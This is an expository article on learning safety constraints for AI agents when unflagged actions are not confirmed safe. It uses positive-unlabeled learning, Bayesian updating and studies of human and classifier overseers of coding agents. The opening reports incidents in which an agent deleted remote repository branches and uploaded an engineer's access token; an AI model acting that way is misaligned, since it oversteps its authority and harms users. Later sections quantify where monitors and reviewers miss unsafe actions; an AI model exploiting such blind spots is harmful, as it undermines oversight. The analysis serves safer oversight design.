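# Learning safety constraints when unflagged actions are not confirmed safe

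## Flags, silence and what the agent has to learn

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or moving a robot's arm. Some of these actions do harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the permission system in its coding agent, gives cases from an internal incident log. In one, the agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster. A common safeguard is an overseer, a person or second system that reviews the agent's actions and can flag them as unsafe. To learn from these flags, the agent has to work out what the flagged actions have in common so that it can avoid similar ones later.

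Actions without a flag are hard to interpret, and they usually make up nearly the whole record. This section calls the absence of a flag silence. An overseer may have stayed silent because the action was safe, because the danger was hard to see, or because nobody looked. The last two explanations are quite plausible. In a study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid professional testers worked through coding sessions in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. They were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so the figure may not carry over to other overseers. But if approval is such weak evidence of safety even when the software explicitly asks for a decision, silence from someone who had no prompt to answer is presumably no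 better.

Medical records have the same gap. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey by Bekker and Davis (2020), uses diabetes as an example. A patient's record lists the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but usually not the ones the patient is free of, and many people with diabetes never get a diagnosis. Someone using these records to build a program that predicts diabetes from age, family history and fatigue would have one group of people known to have the disease and a much larger group who may or may not have it, but no group known to be free of it.

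Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning trains a classifier (a program that sorts cases into two classes) on data in which some members of one class are labeled and everything else is unlabeled. The class with the labels is called "positive" by convention. For an agent under oversight, positive means unsafe, and the label is the flag.

### Notation and an invented example

An action's features, x, are the details in its log entry that a program can use, such as the command, the folder and the user's request. Its safety status, y, is 1 if the action is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Its flag status, s, is 1 if the overseer flagged it and 0 if the overseer stayed silent. The agent has x and s for every action, but it knows y only where s = 1, assuming flags are correct.

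That assumption suits a careful human reviewer better than an automatic monitor. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined the alarms that mainstream safety monitors raised over agents' behavior and found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of them, depending on the monitor and the data set, concerned safe behavior. An alarm from such a monitor counts as a flag in the sense used here only after someone has confirmed it.

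In an invented data set, a software agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 9,000 are safe and 1,000 are unsafe. Half of the unsafe actions are obvious ones, in which the agent deletes files outside its own folder, and the overseer flags 55% of these. The other half are subtle ones, in which the agent writes a password to a log file, and the overseer flags 5% of these. Each kind is always unsafe and can be recognized from its features.

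Three probabilities describe an action with features x. The true risk, r(x), is the probability that the action is unsafe. The flag propensity, e(x), is the probability that the overseer flags the action, given that it is unsafe. The observed flag probability, g(x), is the probability that the overseer flags the action, whether or not it is safe.

| Kind of action | Number | r(x) | e(x) | g(x) | Flagged | Silent |
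|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes files outside its folder | 500 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 275 | 225 |
| Writes a password to a log | 500 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25 | 475 |
| Anything else | 9,000 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 9,000 |
| All actions | 10,000 | α = 0.10 | c = 0.30 | 0.03 | 300 | 9,700 |

A short derivation, which Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, set out in nearly this form, links the three. A flagged action is either unsafe or safe, so the probability of a flag splits into two parts:

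g(x) = P(flag | unsafe, x) · P(unsafe | x) + P(flag | safe, x) · P(safe | x)

Flags are correct, so the overseer never flags a safe action and the second part is zero. In the first part, the two factors are the flag propensity and the true risk. Hence

g(x) = e(x) · r(x).

The same step works for the whole record. Let α, the unsafe rate, be the share of all actions that are unsafe, and let c, the flag rate, be the share of unsafe actions that the overseer flags. (In PU learning, these are called the class prior and the label frequency.) Then P(s = 1) = αc. In the example, α is 0.10 and c is 0.30, the average of 0.55 and 0.05 over two groups of equal size, so 3% of actions carry a flag.

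The agent has to learn r(x), but it can only estimate g(x) from the log. About 5% of password-writing actions in the log drew a flag. The action could always be unsafe, with the overseer catching one case in twenty, as is true in the example, or it could be unsafe one time in twenty, with the overseer catching every case. Both give g(x) = 0.05, and a longer log of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) point out in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that if any case can have any propensity, nobody can tell whether a missing label comes from a low propensity or from a low probability of being positive. PU methods get around this with further assumptions about the flagging, the actions or both. A common one, selected completely at random (SCAR), is that every unsafe action has the same chance of a flag. The example violates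 SCAR and satisfies only the weaker selected at random (SAR) assumption, under which that chance depends on the recorded features.

The flag propensity can combine several events. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives a medical example in which doctors test both ill and healthy patients but may store only the positive results. The propensity is then the chance that a doctor tests the patient, multiplied by the chance that a positive result is recorded. Similarly, if an overseer inspects an action, finds nothing wrong and writes nothing down, the log looks the same as if no one had inspected it. A log with a separate entry for "inspected, no problem found" would hold more information than PU learning assumes.

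### Treating silence as safety

The simplest way to deal with the 9,700 silent actions is to count them all as safe. This is the closed-world assumption, a term from database theory. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, explained it with an airline's flight table. If the table has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, a user may conclude that the flight does not connect them. Non-flights far outnumber flights, so listing them all would be absurd, and the convention makes it unnecessary. Reiter stated that the convention presumes total knowledge of the domain. An airline has that knowledge of its own timetable, but the overseer in the example has flagged only 300 of the 1,000 unsafe actions, so the assumption would wrongly count the other 700 as safe.

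Bekker and Davis call the assumption naive and plainly false for PU data, but say people often make it in practice because it lets them use standard methods for fully labeled data. In the example, a classifier that learns to tell flagged actions from silent ones learns g(x), so it gives file deletion a score of 0.55 and password-writing a score of 0.05. If the agent then refuses whatever scores above one half, it stops deleting files outside its folder but continues writing passwords to logs. Every one of those password-writing actions is unsafe, but their score is low because only 25 are flagged and the other 475 are silent.

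Some work on learning agents does not assume that unflagged actions are safe. In *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, Zhang and Guo (2025) trained simulated robots with the help of recorded demonstrations, some of which ended in a safety violation. They used these violations in place of an overseer's flags, labeling a decision unsafe if a violation followed within a fixed number of steps. They left all other decisions unlabeled rather than calling them safe, because a decision can bring a robot very close to a violation without causing one in that time.

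### One log or two collections

PU data come about in two ways, and formulas made for one can give wrong answers on the other. In the single-sample version, the overseer flags some of the unsafe actions in one log, and the remaining actions form the unlabeled set. The 10,000-action example is of this type. In the two-sample version, someone gathers a set of known positives and, separately, an unlabeled sample from the whole population. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) mentions medical studies that compare diagnosed patients with a control group, which is supposed to be healthy but may include people with undiagnosed disease.

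An agent's developer can easily end up with data of the second type. Anthropic tested its permission classifier on data that included 52 dangerous actions, taken from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, and 10,000 tool calls from employees' ordinary work. Used as PU data, these would be two samples. Dividing 52 by 10,000 would not give the rate at which overseers flag actions, because the developer chose the size of each sample. In a single log, 300 flags among 10,000 actions would give that rate, αc, directly as 0.03.

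The unlabeled sets differ too. In the single-sample version the flagged actions have left the unlabeled set, which lowers the share of unsafe actions in it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, give that share, in the present notation, as

(1 − c)α / (1 − cα).

With α = 0.10 and c = 0.30, the unsafe share is 0.07 / 0.97, or 7.2%, which matches the 700 unsafe actions among the 9,700 silent ones. Wang and colleagues state the formula for a constant flag propensity, but it also holds in the example because the share depends only on counts. An unlabeled sample drawn separately from all the agent's actions would contain 10% unsafe ones. The gap is small here because the overseer flags only 30% of unsafe actions. If it flagged 90%, the silent set would be about 1.1% unsafe, and a method that assumed 10% would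 be badly off. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues found that algorithms designed for two samples lost a good deal of accuracy on single-sample data unless corrected for the difference, and that earlier comparisons had mostly not accounted for this.

Some methods start with labels for safe behavior instead of unsafe behavior. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Peng and Billard (2024) had a robot learn to keep its distance from cups by watching an expert. Everything the expert did counts as safe, and what the robot tries on its own is unlabeled. Yan and colleagues likewise start from a small set of behavior known to be safe and look for more of it among the alarms. The same mathematics applies with the classes exchanged, but "positive" then means safe, so readers have to check which meaning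 each paper uses.

### Two kinds of mistake

The agent uses what it learns to choose a permitted set, the actions it treats as safe enough to take. It can make a false-safe error, which puts an unsafe action in the set, or a false alarm, which keeps a safe action out.

Allowing an unsafe action usually does more harm than blocking a safe one. When Anthropic's classifier blocks a harmless action, the agent receives a refusal with a reason and usually finds another way, so the mistake leads to one retry. A leaked access token or a damaged production database can do much more harm, some of it permanent. False-safe errors are also harder to notice. A user whose agent keeps refusing ordinary work will complain, but an unsafe action that the agent permits and the overseer misses is logged as another unflagged action, and the next round of training may count it as evidence of safety.

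False alarms also do harm. Yan and colleagues point to the time reviewers spend on each one and the loss of trust in later warnings. An agent that refused everything would make no false-safe errors, but it would also do no work. Anthropic's figures illustrate the trade-off. The first stage of its classifier, a quick filter, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones. With a second, slower stage added, the system blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but let through 17% of dangerous ones, though the 17% figure is based on just 52 cases. If the same rates held for the 10,000-action example, the second stage would prevent 729 false alarms and add 104 false-safe errors. That would be worthwhile only if a false-safe error were less than about seven times as harmful as a false alarm. If 1% of the actions were unsafe instead of 10%, the break-even point would be about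 77 times. How cautious the agent should be therefore depends on α as well as on the harm from each kind of error, and the flags alone are not enough to determine α.

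## What silence shows about a single action

How much an agent learns from not getting a flag depends on the flag propensity, e(x), which is the probability that an unsafe action would have drawn one. The log does not record e(x), and an agent that knows nothing about it can conclude very little from silence. Even with a good estimate of e(x), one review without a flag often lowers the estimated risk by less than one might expect.

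### What the log allows on its own

Take all actions with the same features x. A share g(x) of them drew a flag, and these are all unsafe. The remaining share, 1 − g(x), is silent. Let q(x) be the probability that a silent one is unsafe. Then

r(x) = g(x) + (1 − g(x)) · q(x).

The log gives g(x) but no information about q(x), which could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the true risk could be anywhere from g(x) to 1. In the 10,000-action example, that range is 5% to 100% for the password-writing actions and 0% to 100% for the 9,000 actions that were never flagged. Flags raise the lower limit, but the absence of flags doesn't reduce the upper limit, however long the log is.

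This is a special case of a result by the econometrician Charles Manski that applies to any population in which some outcomes are unobserved. *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) uses the term "identification region" for the set of values that the data allow. A quantity is partially identified if the data rule out some values but leave more than one possible. Researchers have traditionally added assumptions until they get a single number, and Manski objects that these assumptions are often poorly motivated. He prefers to find the range from the data alone and then work out how much each assumption would narrow it.

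Two common assumptions put the risk at opposite ends of the range. The closed-world assumption sets q(x) to 0, so r(x) equals g(x). The missing-at-random assumption, a reasonable starting point for some surveys, supposes that cases with an unknown outcome resemble cases with a known outcome and the same features. Here the only known outcomes are flagged actions, which are all unsafe, so the assumption implies that every silent action of the same kind is unsafe too. That happens to be right for password-writing in the example. But if one ordinary file edit in a thousand were unsafe and flagged, the agent would have to conclude that all its file edits were unsafe.

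The assumption fails because the overseer can flag only unsafe actions, so whether a safety status is missing depends on the status itself. Statisticians call such data missing not at random. Bekker and colleagues point out that all PU data are of this kind, including data that satisfy SCAR. Jiang and Ding (2018) warn in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* that worst-case ranges for such data are often too wide to be informative. A range from 5% to 100% has this problem.

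### A minimum flag propensity

The agent can narrow the range if it knows that the overseer catches at least some minimum share, e_min, of the unsafe actions with features x. Since g(x) = e(x) · r(x),

r(x) ≤ g(x) / e_min.

If the overseer flags at least a quarter of the unsafe actions of some kind, and 5% of all actions of that kind were flagged, then at most 20% of them are unsafe. The upper bound is much looser when the overseer's minimum flag rate for unsafe actions is low. In the 10,000-action example, the overseer flags at least 5% of each kind of unsafe action, and 3% of all actions in the record were flagged. These figures imply that at most 60% of the actions are unsafe, while the actual rate is 10%.

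Setting the minimum too high is more dangerous, and the developer can't detect the mistake from the log. Suppose a developer wrongly believes that the overseer catches at least a quarter of unsafe password-writing. The developer would put the risk of that action at no more than 20%, when in fact it is 100%. No flag record could contradict this belief, because any value of g(x) is consistent with an overseer who catches every unsafe action, in which case r(x) equals g(x). More generally, Manski points out that data cannot refute an assumption that only concerns the missing outcomes. The log does rule out any propensity e(x) below g(x), since r(x) can't exceed 1, but underestimating the overseer only makes the agent more cautious.

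Manski calls the trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which says that an inference becomes less credible as its assumptions get stronger. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), he adds that researchers can ease this trade-off with richer data and better knowledge of how the data were generated. For an agent under oversight, that means evidence about the overseer, such as results from tests with planted unsafe actions.

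### Updating a risk estimate

If the agent has an estimate of an action's risk from before the review, and a value for e, it can work out a single new estimate with Bayes' theorem. Write r for the earlier estimate. The probability that the action is unsafe and draws no flag is r(1 − e). The probability that it is safe and draws no flag is 1 − r, because a safe action never draws a flag. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

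P(unsafe | silent) = r(1 − e) / (1 − re).

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that the action is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe. Each silent review multiplies the odds by 1 − e. A risk of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. If e is 0.3, one silent review changes the odds to 0.7 to 9, a risk of 7.2%. This matches the unsafe share of the silent actions in the 10,000-action example.

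| Flag propensity e | Risk after one silent review | Risk after five independent silent reviews | Independent silent reviews needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 4.8% | 0.2% | 4 |
| 0.30 | 7.2% | 1.8% | 7 |
| 0.05 | 9.5% | 7.9% | 47 |

Every row starts from a 10% risk that the action is unsafe. An overseer who catches more than half of unsafe actions still leaves nearly half of that risk in place after one review without a flag. One such review brings the risk below 1% only if the overseer catches at least about 91% of unsafe actions.

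The starting estimate, r, matters as much as e. If r is 1, the formula gives 1 whatever the value of e. An agent that already knows writing passwords to logs is always unsafe should learn nothing from the 475 times it did so without a flag. The starting estimate also must not already reflect the same silence. A developer who lowers the estimated risk of a kind of action because it rarely draws flags, and then lowers it again for each unflagged case, has used the same evidence twice.

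### Several silent reviews

The middle columns of the table also show how the error from a wrong value of e grows with each silent review. Suppose the agent believes that e is 0.55 when it is really 0.05. After one silent review, it puts the risk at 4.8% instead of 9.5%, too low by a factor of two. After five, it puts the risk at 0.2% instead of 7.9%, too low by a factor of nearly forty. More silent reviews make the agent more confident that the action is safe, but they don't correct its estimate of e.

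The five-review figures also assume that, when an action is unsafe, each reviewer flags or misses it independently of the others. At e = 0.3, all five miss an unsafe action with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so five silent reviews lower the risk from 10% to 1.8%. But the reviewers may share a blind spot. If none of them can recognize the danger in a certain kind of command, each has a flag propensity of zero for it, and the risk stays at 10% after five silent reviews or a hundred.

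An agent that knows only the reviewers' average performance can easily overlook that they may all miss the same unsafe actions. If five reviewers each catch the same 30% of unsafe actions, the first silent review lowers the risk to 7.2%, and the other four add nothing, because all five miss whatever the first one misses.

Partial overlap is probably more common. Suppose that half of the unsafe actions are obvious and half are subtle, with propensities of 0.55 and 0.05 as in the example, but now the agent can't tell the two kinds apart. The average propensity is again 0.3. Five reviewers all miss an obvious unsafe action with probability 1.8% and a subtle one with probability 77%, so on average they miss 40%, and the risk falls only to 4.2%. An agent that treated the reviews as independent at the average rate would estimate the risk at 1.8%. The reviews overlap even if each reviewer works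 alone, because the same actions are hard for everyone. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from subtle actions, and further silence from similar reviewers reduces it very slowly.

### Many actions and no flags

Often the agent has many actions of one kind, none of which was flagged. Doctors face the same problem when a complication has not occurred in any patient. A common answer is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (1983). If an event has not occurred in any of n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

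If each action is flagged with probability g, independently of the others, then the probability that none of n actions is flagged is (1 − g)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for g gives the rule's limit of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 actions without a flag, the limit is 1%. If the flag probability were higher, a run of 300 unflagged actions would occur less than 5% of the time.

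Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon usually notices when a patient dies. An overseer may not notice an unsafe action, and the rule limits only the probability of a flag. To get a limit on the unsafe rate, the agent has to divide by the flag propensity:

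unsafe rate ≤ 3 / (n · e).

With 300 silent actions, the unsafe rate is at most 1.8% if e is 0.55 and at most 20% if e is 0.05. In the second case, the 300 actions give roughly as much information as 15 perfectly checked actions. To lower the limit to 1%, the agent would need about 545 silent actions at e = 0.55 and 6,000 at e = 0.05. If the agent knows only that e is above zero, no number of silent actions is enough to reach that limit.

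Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarizing such trials, tells readers to ask how thoroughly the trials looked for side effects before applying the rule. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators' guidance recommends the rule even for side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale. The guidance advises companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from voluntary reports by doctors and patients. The likely reason is that nobody knows what share of cases people report, which is the same problem as not knowing e.

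The number n can also mislead. The rule assumes that the actions are independent and equally likely to draw a flag. If an agent runs the same command 300 times in one session and the overseer glances at the session once, the log shows 300 unflagged actions, but there was only one review. Basiri and Brunsdon (2022) caution in *Missing data as data* that the rule requires the effective sample size, which can be much smaller than the number of records. They also give an example of zeros that come from a gap in coverage. Burglary counts based on insurance claims show no burglaries among people without insurance, who tend to have low incomes and may not be able to afford alarms. An analyst who trusted those zeros would see many homes with neither alarms nor burglaries, and would underestimate how well alarms prevent burglary. Similarly, an agent that works mostly in folders that nobody reviews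 would get no flags there and would overestimate how safe its actions are.

### Limits are not estimates

A 95% limit is deliberately pessimistic, so an agent that treats it as a best guess can make bad choices. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this objection from a Bayesian point of view. It argues for being candid rather than conservative, by starting from prior knowledge and using the whole distribution of possible risks.

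Suppose an agent can reach its goal with either of two actions, and the overseer is equally good at catching problems with both. The agent has taken the first action 30 times without a flag, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 10% on its flag probability. It has taken the second 1,000 times and drawn 50 flags, which gives an upper limit of about 6%. If the agent chose the action with the smaller upper limit, it would take the second, which has already been unsafe at least 50 times. If it instead started with all flag probabilities equally likely and used the average of the updated distribution, it would estimate 3.1% for the first action and 5.1% for the second, and choose the first.

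*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that risk estimates also become more pessimistic when an agent combines upper limits. Suppose an agent has completed a ten-step task 300 times without a flag. Applying the rule of three to whole tasks gives an upper limit of 1% on the probability of a flag per task. Applying it to each step and adding the ten results gives a limit of 10% from the same data.

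Supporters of the Bayesian approach acknowledge that when an event has never happened, the choice of prior has a large influence on the result. Two standard priors meant to express ignorance, the uniform and the Jeffreys prior, give average flag probabilities of 0.33% and 0.17% after 300 silent actions. This factor of two may not matter much here, but an error in e can matter far more, since changing e from 0.55 to 0.05 multiplies the implied unsafe rate by eleven.

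### Absence of evidence

Philosophers usually hold that absence of evidence can be evidence of absence if the evidence would probably have turned up had there been something to find. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, calls this the Probabilistic View.

The calculations above support the reply, because silence is some evidence of safety whenever e is above zero, but the strength of that evidence depends on e. Starting from a risk of 10%, one silent review lowers the risk by 5.2 percentage points at e = 0.55, by 2.8 at e = 0.3 and by 0.5 at e = 0.05. The drop is nearly proportional to e, but only because the starting risk is low. At a starting risk of 100%, there is no drop at all. The saying is therefore a reasonable warning about an overseer who catches one unsafe action in twenty, but it is poor advice if the overseer catches nineteen in twenty.

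Brewer objects that the Probabilistic View does not fit how scientists who study the distant past reason, since they often treat missing evidence as significant even when the chance of finding any was never high. On his own Pragmatic View, such an argument is warranted because it gives researchers a framework for investigating related hypotheses, such as why the evidence might be missing. This seems to justify further investigation but gives little reason to believe the conclusion. An unexpected lack of flags in a folder could prompt a developer to check whether anyone reviews it. Until someone has checked, the agent has little more reason than before to think its actions there are safe.

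The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied an everyday version of the argument, in which someone rejects a claim because "if p were true one would have heard about it by now" (quoted in Gerken (2012), *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*). *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists Goldberg's five conditions for such reasoning to be reliable: a source covers the subject, it does so reliably, enough time has passed for news to arrive, no news has arrived, and the person would have received any news that did arrive.

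For an agent, all of these except the silence itself are parts of e. The time condition is easy to overlook. Suppose an overseer eventually flags 55% of unsafe actions, but only a tenth of those flags arrive within an hour. An hour after the action, the effective propensity is 0.055, and silence has lowered a 10% risk only to 9.5%. If the agent waits for the remaining flags and none arrives, it can put the risk at 4.8%. An agent that repeats the action after an hour because nobody has complained is relying on silence before most flags would have arrived.

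Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, uses Goldberg's idea to defend trust in experts who leave some objections unanswered, but he limits it to matters that would make news. If climate scientists overturned their main conclusions, the public would hear of it. If they lowered the bottom of their estimate for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 2.5 to 2.45 degrees, most people would not. Levy thinks this limit matters little, because the argument still works for the broad claims on which people base their decisions. An agent can't assume that its most harmful actions will also be the most noticeable. A password in a log file attracts much less attention than a deleted folder, and it may do more damage.

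Levy also accepts that people can wrongly believe they have this kind of coverage without being aware of anything that would reveal the mistake. An agent with 300 unflagged actions is in a similar position, because its log would be identical whether the overseer would have caught every unsafe action or never looked. The unsafe rate is at most about 1% in the first case but could be anything up to 100% in the second.

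## Which unsafe actions overseers flag

An agent rarely has a separate measurement of the flag propensity, e(x), for every kind of action, so PU methods assume something about how e(x) varies between them. The most convenient assumption is that e(x) is constant, but studies of people supervising software agents and robots suggest that it varies, for reasons that often have little to do with how dangerous an action is.

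### SCAR, SAR and the probabilistic gap

Under SCAR, every unsafe action has the same chance of a flag:

e(x) = c, so g(x) = c · r(x).

The observed flag probability g(x) is then the true risk r(x) multiplied by the constant c. Bekker and Davis list several consequences. Ranking actions by g(x) also ranks them by r(x), and dividing g(x) by c gives r(x). The flagged actions are a random sample of the unsafe ones, so a rule that blocks 90% of flagged actions will block about 90% of all unsafe actions. A developer could test such a rule without identifying any unsafe actions that overseers missed.

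These shortcuts fail in the 10,000-action example, where SCAR is false. Dividing by c = 0.30 gives file deletion an impossible risk of 183%, and gives password-writing a risk of 17%, although it is always unsafe. A developer who knew c would notice the 183%, and statistical tests can look for less obvious violations of SCAR. A rule that blocked only file deletion would stop 275 of the 300 flagged actions, or 92%, but only half of all unsafe actions. Because the 92% looks like a good result, it would not alert the developer to the unsafe actions the rule misses.

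Under SAR, the propensity can be any function of the recorded features, so the flagged actions are a biased sample of the unsafe ones. According to Bekker and Davis, each kind of action's share of the flags is its share of the unsafe actions multiplied by e(x)/c, the ratio of its propensity to the average. In the example, file deletion makes up half of the unsafe actions and its propensity is 1.83 times the average, so it makes up 92% of the flags.

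If the developer knows e(x), dividing g(x) by it still gives the true risk. Without e(x), even the ranking of actions by risk can be wrong. Suppose that half of the file deletions in the example were harmless. Their observed flag probability would fall to 0.275, still more than five times that of password-writing, although password-writing would now be twice as risky. The ranking reverses whenever the riskier action's propensity is lower by a larger factor than its risk is higher.

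The probabilistic-gap assumption lies between SCAR and SAR. It says that unsafe actions are less likely to draw a flag the more they resemble safe ones. The probabilistic gap is the probability that an action is unsafe minus the probability that it is safe, which is r(x) − (1 − r(x)), or 2r(x) − 1. The assumption is that

e(x) = f(2r(x) − 1),

where f is an increasing function. A riskier action then has a higher propensity as well as a higher risk. Since g(x) is the product of the two, it also rises with risk, and the ranking is correct even if nobody knows f.

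The table shows what a log would contain for three invented kinds of action under each assumption. Under SCAR, the propensity is 0.3 for all three. Under SAR, it is 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6, from the riskiest action to the least risky. Under the probabilistic gap, it is 0.6 times the true risk.

| True risk r(x) | g(x) under SCAR | g(x) under the probabilistic gap | g(x) under SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27% | 48.6% | 4.5% |
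| 50% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 10% | 3% | 0.6% | 6% |

In the SAR column, the most dangerous action has the lowest flag probability. The probabilistic-gap column has the right order but exaggerates the differences. The top action is nine times as risky as the bottom one but is flagged 81 times as often. Bekker and Davis describe a way to find reliable negatives under the probabilistic-gap assumption by taking the unlabeled cases that rank below every labeled one. For an agent, these would be the safest available actions, but not necessarily safe ones. If the log is short, they could easily include an action that is unsafe one time in ten.

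The assumption also treats two kinds of difficulty as one. An action can be hard to classify because its features fit both safe and unsafe cases, or because people tend not to see the danger. The probabilistic gap measures only the first kind. In the example, password-writing is always unsafe, so its gap is as large as that of file deletion, and the assumption implies that the two have equal propensities. But the propensity is 0.05 for password-writing and 0.55 for file deletion. A program could identify every case of password-writing from the log, but people reading the log mostly overlook it.

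### Four reasons for silence

For an unsafe action to end up with a flag, someone has to look at it, notice the danger, decide to react, and do so soon enough for the flag to be attached to the right action. The flag propensity is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

e(x) = P(looks) · P(notices) · P(reacts) · P(in time).

Suppose an overseer looks at 60% of unsafe actions, notices the danger in 70% of those, and reacts to 80% of the dangers noticed, and 90% of those reactions come in time. The overseer then flags about 30% of unsafe actions, the same rate as in the 10,000-action example. About 70% go unflagged even though no single step looks especially bad.

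The log shows only the product of the four factors, but separating them matters because they affect different actions and call for different remedies. If the overseer chooses at random which actions to look at, the first factor is the same for every action and does not harm SCAR. The other three depend on the action, the overseer and the moment.

### Nobody looked

The best recent figures on how much people check an agent's actions come from coding agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed use of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, when the default settings asked users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

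Many users also approve whole classes of commands in advance. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. When a rule covers a command, the user gets no prompt to refuse, so the propensity is zero unless the user is watching for other reasons.

If automatic approval were unrelated to what the agent was doing, it would lower every propensity by the same factor and SCAR could still hold. Some evidence suggests that the two are related. In traffic from Anthropic's business customers, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security holes. If people flagged the same share of the unsafe actions they saw on both kinds of task, an unsafe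 action on a complex task would be about 23% less likely to be flagged. The 87% and 67% figures come from an AI model's classification of individual actions, and some customers may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed, which is plausible. But interruptions are a poor substitute for flags. Users most often interrupted because the agent needed missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow or excessive (17%). The other three of the top five reasons were that the user had received enough help, wanted to take the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. Some of the corrections may have concerned harmful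 actions, but none of the listed reasons is specifically about harm, so an agent that counted every interruption as a flag would mostly learn what annoys people.

Since August 2026, Claude Code has by default used a classifier instead of approval prompts on most individual and team plans. This greatly reduces the number of unreviewed actions, but any action the classifier misses will usually run without a person being asked to approve it.

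### The overseer looked and missed it

Users approved 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, but most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative because every tester saw one clearly dangerous command. They refused it about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

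Habit probably explains the difference, since almost every earlier prompt had been harmless. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. Whatever the cause, the propensity for similar commands differed by a factor of more than three depending on when they appeared. An agent that assumed SCAR would conclude that its commands became safer as a session went on. To avoid this error, the agent has to treat the number of earlier prompts as one of the features on which e(x) depends, so the log has to record that number for each action.

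Overseers' decisions also seem to depend on what they are shown. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap doesn't measure how well they detect danger. But it suggests that the same people who approve commands almost automatically will read and question a plan.

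In the experiment, people were also less likely to catch the dangerous commands that an automated classifier missed. Anthropic ran its classifier on the same 1,053 commands, and it blocked 937. The testers caught 137 of those (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that the classifier let through (5%). The second figure is based on very few cases, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. If the pattern held in ordinary use, people who reviewed only what the classifier let through would have a flag propensity of about 0.05. A developer who used the overall figure of 0.136 would then greatly overestimate how strongly the absence of a flag indicates that an action is safe.

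These were obvious dangers, chosen so that a professional should recognize them. For subtle ones the propensity is presumably lower.

### The overseer noticed and let it pass

People also withhold feedback on purpose. Dog trainers, for example, often reward good behavior and ignore bad behavior. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015), Loftin, Peng and colleagues studied whether people who train software agents do the same. Participants taught a cartoon dog to chase rats that approached from different sides of the screen. After each move, they could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

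*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) introduced a model in which each trainer has two probabilities of staying silent. The trainer withholds a reward with probability μ⁺ after judging an action correct, and withholds a punishment with probability μ⁻ after judging it incorrect. The trainer misjudges the action with probability ε. If ε is zero, silence multiplies the odds that the action was incorrect by μ⁻/μ⁺.

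An overseer who can only flag never rewards anything, so μ⁺ is 1 and μ⁻ is 1 − e. Silence then multiplies the odds that the action is unsafe by 1 − e, which is the rule for updating a risk estimate after one silent review. If the overseer can also praise, silence may be evidence of danger. In the table, "unsafe" replaces "incorrect", the risk before the silence is 10%, and ε is zero. The values of μ are illustrative, and the last column gives the number of volunteers' training sessions in which Loftin and colleagues observed each strategy.

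| Strategy | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Risk after silence | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 50% | 125 |
| Rewards and punishes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 93 |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.2% | 6 |
| Rarely reacts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% | 3 |
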